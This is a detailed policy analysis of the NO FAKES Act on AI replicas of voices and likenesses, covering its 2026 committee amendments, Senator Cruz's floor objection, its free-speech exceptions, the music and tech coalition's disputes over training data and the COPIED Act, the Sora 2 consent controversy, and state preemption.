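A 2025 survey is better evidence because its wording is public. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered "deepfakes" on social media, survey finds* reports that 80% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats thought platforms should have to remove unauthorized deepfakes "just as they would pull down copyrighted music". The bill has a similar requirement, but the question did not mention parody, mistaken removals or the cost to small platforms.

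The campaign could also cite the White House's legislative framework for AI, which the RIAA quotes. In it, the White House recommends that Congress consider federal protection against unauthorized replicas, with exceptions for parody, satire and news. The bill's Republican critics could cite the same passage, because the White House also asks Congress to stop people from abusing such a law "to stifle free speech online".

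### The committee vote and the manager's amendment

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026. Coons called it a "real compromise" reached after long talks with the groups it would affect. The labels, studios, unions and large platforms had each accepted terms they once opposed, but people who upload videos got only the right to send a counter-notice, which platforms can ignore.

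The committee advanced the bill by voice vote, so there is no record of how each senator voted. The sponsors describe the vote as unanimous, but Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) shows that four members had reservations. Republicans Mike Lee of Utah, Eric Schmitt of Missouri and Ted Cruz of Texas raised concerns about free speech. Lee said the bill should not "inadvertently chill free speech" while protecting creators. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought the text had "substantially improved" but wanted its duties to better fit streaming services, video game developers and upload platforms "of all sizes".

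Before the vote, the committee adopted a manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders assemble. Coons and Blackburn offered it as the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which replaces the bill's whole text. One change protects anyone whose computer-generated character looks or sounds like a real person purely by coincidence. The real person must also either lack public recognition or have a likeness with no commercial value. A disclaimer does not count as evidence of coincidence. The clause is useful to AI companies and film studios because a generated face may well resemble a stranger's.

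The amendment partly addresses Padilla's concern about games. Characters that players create or customize inside a video game no longer count as user uploads, so a game does not take on the takedown and fingerprinting duties of an upload platform just because players design lookalikes.

The amendment also benefits performers. The May text allowed an "authorized representative" to sign a license for a living adult. The amendment requires the adult's own signature, which should stop a manager from licensing a singer's voice without the singer seeing the contract. Licenses under union contracts remain exempt, so Rothman's objection to them still applies. The amendment also prevents creditors from seizing a living person's replica right in bankruptcy.

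The amendment's largest change may be to protection after death. To renew that protection after the first ten years, heirs must show recent authorized public use of the voice or likeness. The amendment counts the commercial availability of an old recording or film as public use, so the heirs of any singer whose albums remain on sale would qualify, though they would still have to file for each renewal.

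The amendment also gives the heirs of people who died ten or more years before enactment a 90-day window to register. John Lennon died in December 1980, so his heirs could probably register and keep the right until the 70-year limit runs out in December 2050. In 2024 the film studios argued that the dead have no livelihood to protect. This provision goes against that argument, but the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026) still lists the MPA as an endorser.

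### Cruz blocks the bill

The committee sent the amended bill to the full Senate on June 24. Blackburn tried to pass it on September 30 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a recorded vote but fails if one senator objects. Cruz came to the floor and objected.

Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, reports that Cruz argued the bill was not ready. He asked whether it might cover AI images and videos like those President Trump posts, or satire from The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill posed no threat to free speech and was aimed at online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Cruz said he was "happy to work with" her but objected "at least as of now."

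Coons called the measure "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" and pointed to its hearings, technical reviews and committee work. The bill had gone through those stages, but they had not resolved the free-speech concerns Cruz had raised in committee three months earlier. In October, *First Amendment Concerns Delay Radio's AI Deepfake Shield* (Coats, 2026) described the bill as stalled, a setback for the radio broadcasters who had endorsed it.

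Cruz pointed to his own TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only major AI-related bill to become law in this Congress. That law covers only intimate images, which is much narrower than covering every realistic copy of a face or voice. Cruz had blocked a different AI safety bill the day before, and a wider AI package that would have included NO FAKES had already failed.

### Do the exceptions protect satire, news and documentaries?

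The Onion would have a good defense, because the bill excludes replicas used in "bona fide" satire or parody "consistent with the public interest". The exclusion for documentaries doesn't cover works that create a false impression, but the satire exclusion has no such limit, so deadpan satire does not lose protection merely because some viewers believe it. But a judge could interpret "bona fide" and "public interest" to rule out a joke as too cruel or too partisan.

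Whether the bill would prohibit one of Trump's posts would depend on its content. An obviously artificial image is not "highly realistic" and falls outside the bill. A realistic video mocking an opponent could qualify as satire or commentary. A realistic video showing the opponent calmly confessing to a crime, with no sign of a joke, would be much harder to defend, and labeling it as AI-generated would not by itself be a defense. Cruz's examples point to a real uncertainty, but they do not show that the bill bans political satire.

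News organizations have firmer protection. They can show a replica if it is the subject of a report or materially relevant to it, so a broadcast can play a fake to debunk it. Documentaries and biographical films can also use replicas, even with some fictionalization, unless viewers would think the result is an authentic recording in which the person took part. A filmmaker who clones a dead president's voice to read his letters should be safe if the audience understands that it is a re-creation, but is at risk if it sounds like archive tape.

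The bill treats music more strictly. A biopic that puts a singer's cloned voice on its soundtrack cannot claim the biographical exclusion unless the First Amendment protects that use of the voice. The MPA had objected to similar wording in Tennessee's law.

After the committee vote, Amy Bos, vice president of NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, made a broader case against the bill. She said it gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful material, has an "unworkable" counter-notice provision and fails to set a uniform national standard.

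She is right about the national standard, since the bill preserves state replica laws in force by January 2, 2025, even though the RIAA promised "one national rule". Her description of the counter-notice is only slightly too strong, because some uploaders will find a notary and some platforms will restore their work.

The exceptions address Cruz's objection better than her point about removal, because they determine who wins in court and a platform has to act long before a court rules. The bill does require complainants to state a good-faith belief that no exclusion for satire, news or similar speech applies, and a complainant who never considered the question could owe $25,000. This should deter careless complaints from record labels and other frequent senders, but it will deter fewer politicians, who can sincerely believe that a video mocking them is not satire. The sponsors could meet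 much of this objection without weakening the right itself by requiring platforms to restore material after a valid counter-notice and dropping the notary requirement.

### What remains before January 2027

One senator can block unanimous consent but not an ordinary vote. To pass the bill over Cruz's objection, the sponsors would need Senate leaders to schedule floor time and, in practice, 60 votes to end debate. The House would also have to pass it. Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced the companion bill, H.R. 8915, in May.

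This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. The sponsors would have to introduce a new bill and take it through committee again. Tillis did not run for reelection, and his term ends the same day. Blackburn ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026 and would have to leave the Senate to take office if she won.

In 2024, the senators chose a cutoff that was still in the future, January 2, 2025. If they keep that date, each year of delay also adds newer state laws that the federal act would partly override.

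## Where the coalition's members agree and disagree on AI policy

The organizations that endorsed the 2026 bill agree that distributing a realistic copy of a person should require that person's consent. Most also want one federal standard for these copies, and they generally treat AI as a legitimate creative tool. In the statements that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published in May 2026, the record companies sound much like the AI developers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says his company is "all in". Robert Kyncl of Warner Music expects the bill to enable "a new wave of technological breakthroughs", and Sony Music hopes it will allow "AI innovation and creativity to flourish".

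The coalition's members agree on regulating what AI systems produce. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) recommends that the rules for everyday AI products "address outputs, not inputs", and Google supports a national standard against unauthorized fakes of singers, which are outputs. But the technology companies and the music industry want opposite policies on inputs, the recordings that developers use to train models.

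### Training on copyrighted work

AI developers train models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it copyrighted. Whether they need licenses depends on fair use, an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider, among other things, how much the new use transforms the original and whether it damages the original's market.

Some of the bill's endorsers in the music industry also brought up AI training or payment when they praised it. David Israelite, who heads the National Music Publishers' Association, said that "more needs to be done, including protections against unlicensed training". Elizabeth Matthews of ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, asked Congress to write "transparency, consent, compensation, credit, and global consistency" into law.

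OpenAI had asked the government for nearly the reverse. In a March 2025 filing, signed by Lehane, on the White House's planned AI strategy, OpenAI (2025) argued that fair use already covers training. It said its models extract patterns from works instead of reproducing them, and so create something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". It also argued, on national security grounds, that Chinese developers will use copyrighted data whatever the law says, and that if American companies can't, "the race for AI is effectively over".

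Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), filed the same day, makes the more practical argument that fair use spares developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. Google's 2026 paper compares training on the public web to an art student walking through a gallery. Google would let website owners opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs may collect from a site.

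OpenAI's claim about commercial value is least convincing for music. A chatbot trained on a novel rarely replaces the novel, but a song generator trained on pop recordings makes more pop recordings. Mitch Glazier of the RIAA complains of "synthetic recordings that unfairly compete with original works". The argument about China gives Congress a reason to want cheap training data, but it doesn't show that current law makes the data free. Google's point about negotiations is strong for the open web, where a developer might have to find millions of owners, but weaker for commercial recordings, because Universal, Sony and Warner control a large share of them. Google also says it already pays for some specialized, non-public content.

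The bill avoids the dispute over AI training by having no rule on it, which probably allowed OpenAI and the music publishers to endorse the same text. That leaves the courts to decide whether training is fair use. Complete Music Update's *Google says AI training is definitely fair use* (2026) counts dozens of lawsuits between copyright owners and AI companies, and PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* reports that judges disagree. Some of the bill's endorsers are opponents in court. For example, the Authors Guild sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on novelists' books.

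A group of independent musicians has also sued Google. As of June 2026, according to Complete Music Update, Google was seeking dismissal without a ruling on fair use, arguing that the musicians gave permission when they uploaded their videos to YouTube. YouTube's Suzana Carlos had told senators that the company shares training data "in accordance with our agreements", and Google's defense suggests that it reads those agreements very broadly. If Google wins on that ground, musicians who rely on YouTube to reach listeners could find they have licensed their work for training without pay, even if other courts reject the fair use argument.

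### The COPIED Act

Only part of the coalition supports the Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act (COPIED Act), which would regulate AI training. Blackburn sponsors the bill with two Democrats, Maria Cantwell of Washington and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. They reintroduced it in 2025 as S. 1396.

The bill concerns provenance information, which is data attached to a file that records where the material came from and whether AI made or altered it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would develop standards for this information and for watermarks. Companies whose AI tools generate creative or journalistic content would have to let owners attach provenance information to their work. The bill would ban removing or tampering with this information, and it would require the owner's permission to train a model on work that carries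 it. Owners could sue violators, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could enforce the law.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes* lists the bill's endorsers. Eight of them also endorsed NO FAKES in 2026: SAG-AFTRA, the RIAA, the Recording Academy, the music publishers, the Nashville songwriters, the broadcasters, the Television Academy and the Human Artistry Campaign. The list does not include OpenAI, Google, IBM or any other AI developer.

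Coalition members' support for the training rule varies. The broadcasters explicitly welcomed a ban on training with their news content without consent and payment. The Recording Academy only praised the sponsors' commitment to ethical AI, and SAG-AFTRA stressed that provenance data would help victims trace whoever made a fake. Glazier was the harshest here, accusing "leading tech companies" of refusing to share basic facts about how they train their models, though in NO FAKES releases he counts AI developers among that bill's champions.

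A company missing from a list of endorsers may have taken no position. The Motion Picture Association is missing too, although its studios have many copyrights to protect. But Google's 2026 paper suggests that the obstacle is the principle that training needs permission, which Google rejects. Google accepts much of what the COPIED Act would do about marking, since it wants Congress to require watermarks and tamper-resistant provenance data for AI-generated material.

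Under the COPIED Act, a songwriter could attach provenance information to a recording, and the restriction on training would follow the file to any site that hosted it. Under Google's approach, only a website's owner could opt out, so a songwriter would have no say over work that appears on somebody else's site. Google also describes honoring an opt-out as responsible practice, not as a legal duty.

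### Sora 2 and the fight over consent

In autumn 2025, OpenAI came into conflict with its allies over Sora 2, a video generator. It released Sora 2 on September 30 with an app for sharing the short videos people made. SAG-AFTRA's leaders liked a feature called "cameo", which let users make replicas of themselves and decide whether others could use them.

OpenAI required people to opt in before users could copy their likenesses, but it let users copy copyrighted characters unless the owners opted out. Its safeguards for people failed, and users produced videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) describes how users soon made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs. Users also depicted Martin Luther King Jr. delivering an altered "I Have a Dream" speech.

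On October 3 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised copyright owners more control over their characters and a share of future revenue. Charles Rivkin replied for the studios in the Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job and that it had to take "immediate and decisive action". According to eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*, the talent agency WME opted all its clients out. Creative Artists Agency (CAA) asked whether OpenAI thought it could "just steal" creative work, and United Talent Agency called such use "exploitation, not innovation".

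In a memo to members that week, SAG-AFTRA's president, Sean Astin, and its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, wrote that "Opt-out isn't consent — let alone informed consent", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2's 'Opt-Out' Copyright Model*. They thought the policy on characters threatened the economic basis of the entire industry. Crabtree-Ireland said in an interview that owners could not feasibly find every use of their material. Glazier makes the same argument for keeping removed fakes from reappearing.

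OpenAI made its concessions on likenesses about two weeks after Altman's promise to copyright owners. It agreed to remove disrespectful videos of King after his estate complained, and on October 20 it issued a joint statement with SAG-AFTRA, Cranston, the agencies CAA and United Talent, and the agents' trade association. In the statement, published by SAG-AFTRA (2025), OpenAI expressed regret over the Cranston videos, said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in, and promised to answer complaints quickly. The signers endorsed the NO FAKES Act, and Altman noted that OpenAI had supported it early. MPR News reported that OpenAI also said it would block well-known characters from its public feed and take down existing videos that broke its rules.

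The joint statement's signers called "consent and compensation" the foundation of an ethical creative industry. OpenAI could agree to that for faces and voices while maintaining that training AI models requires neither. The studios and the RIAA did not sign the statement, which did not mention copyrighted characters.

OpenAI's promise also went further than the bill. Astin wanted the opt-in policy to be "durable" and the protections written into law, but NO FAKES would not require a general video generator to block anything, because its test for AI tools excludes general-purpose products. The bill would probably still have helped Cranston, because Sora's feed seems to count as a platform for user uploads. He could have sent OpenAI a notice, and OpenAI would have had to remove the video and block matching copies to keep its safe harbor, though users could still have generated slightly different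 videos.

Disney, a member of the Motion Picture Association, then tried licensing. It agreed to let Sora users make videos with more than 200 of its characters and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal used stock warrants (rights to buy shares) instead of a cash licensing fee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the deal ended before any money had changed hands. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the closure mainly to the app's heavy use of scarce computing power. Downloads had also fallen 45% by January. The deal's end is therefore weak evidence about whether studios and AI companies can make licensing work. Two months after the announcement, Disney and OpenAI were again listed as endorsers of the bill.

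### The politics of preemption

The members all want one national standard, but they differ on which state laws it should replace. The performers and labels want a single law on replicas. In their 2025 filings, OpenAI and Google asked Congress to override state laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models, a subject NO FAKES does not cover. OpenAI cited 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. It proposed that companies get relief from state rules in return for cooperating voluntarily with the federal government on security.

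Republicans in Congress tried to go much further that summer by adding a moratorium on state AI regulation to the budget bill known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Blackburn and Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version, but she withdrew her support, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Raw Story traces the feud between the two senators to the collapse of that deal.

Much of the entertainment side stood to lose from the moratorium. Depending on how courts read it, it could have suspended replica laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act before Congress passed a replacement. The AFL-CIO opposed the moratorium and endorsed NO FAKES the following year. OpenAI and Google had more to gain from the moratorium, though both had asked for preemption focused on advanced models, not a freeze on all state AI laws.

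The White House's later legislative framework includes a recommendation on replicas that the RIAA and CAA cite in their endorsements. On AI training, the administration says courts should decide whether fair use applies. OpenAI and Google would prefer a clear ruling in their favor, but leaving the question to courts is much better for them than a licensing requirement from Congress. Music publishers would get a right covering replicas but no help with training.

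In June 2026 Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would give performers their property right and leave technology companies with fewer state laws to follow. Her spokesperson told Roll Call that it would include NO FAKES, age verification and the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on the design of online services for minors that had 73 cosponsors. In exchange, the federal government would override some state laws on AI and child safety.

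According to Raw Story, Cruz told President Trump in an Oval Office meeting that summer that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate. The package failed, and the technology industry was divided even on the NO FAKES part, which YouTube and TikTok supported and NetChoice opposed.

Google's position on state laws had softened by then. In its June paper, it said it had supported some state rules on advanced models. It also proposed a national regulator, funded by industry and supervised by the government, to oversee annual audits. It still wanted the federal government to lead on national security.

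The bill's endorsers also valued preemption differently. The Independent Film & Television Alliance praised NO FAKES for its "key preemption clause". The Nashville songwriters liked that the bill would extend Tennessee's protections to the whole country, and the American Bar Association commended its balance between free speech and "state rights". NO FAKES can satisfy all three because it keeps existing state replica laws and blocks many new ones. With a package that also overrode state laws on other uses of AI, the unions and labels would have had to decide how many of those laws to give up for a federal right to their members' voices and faces.
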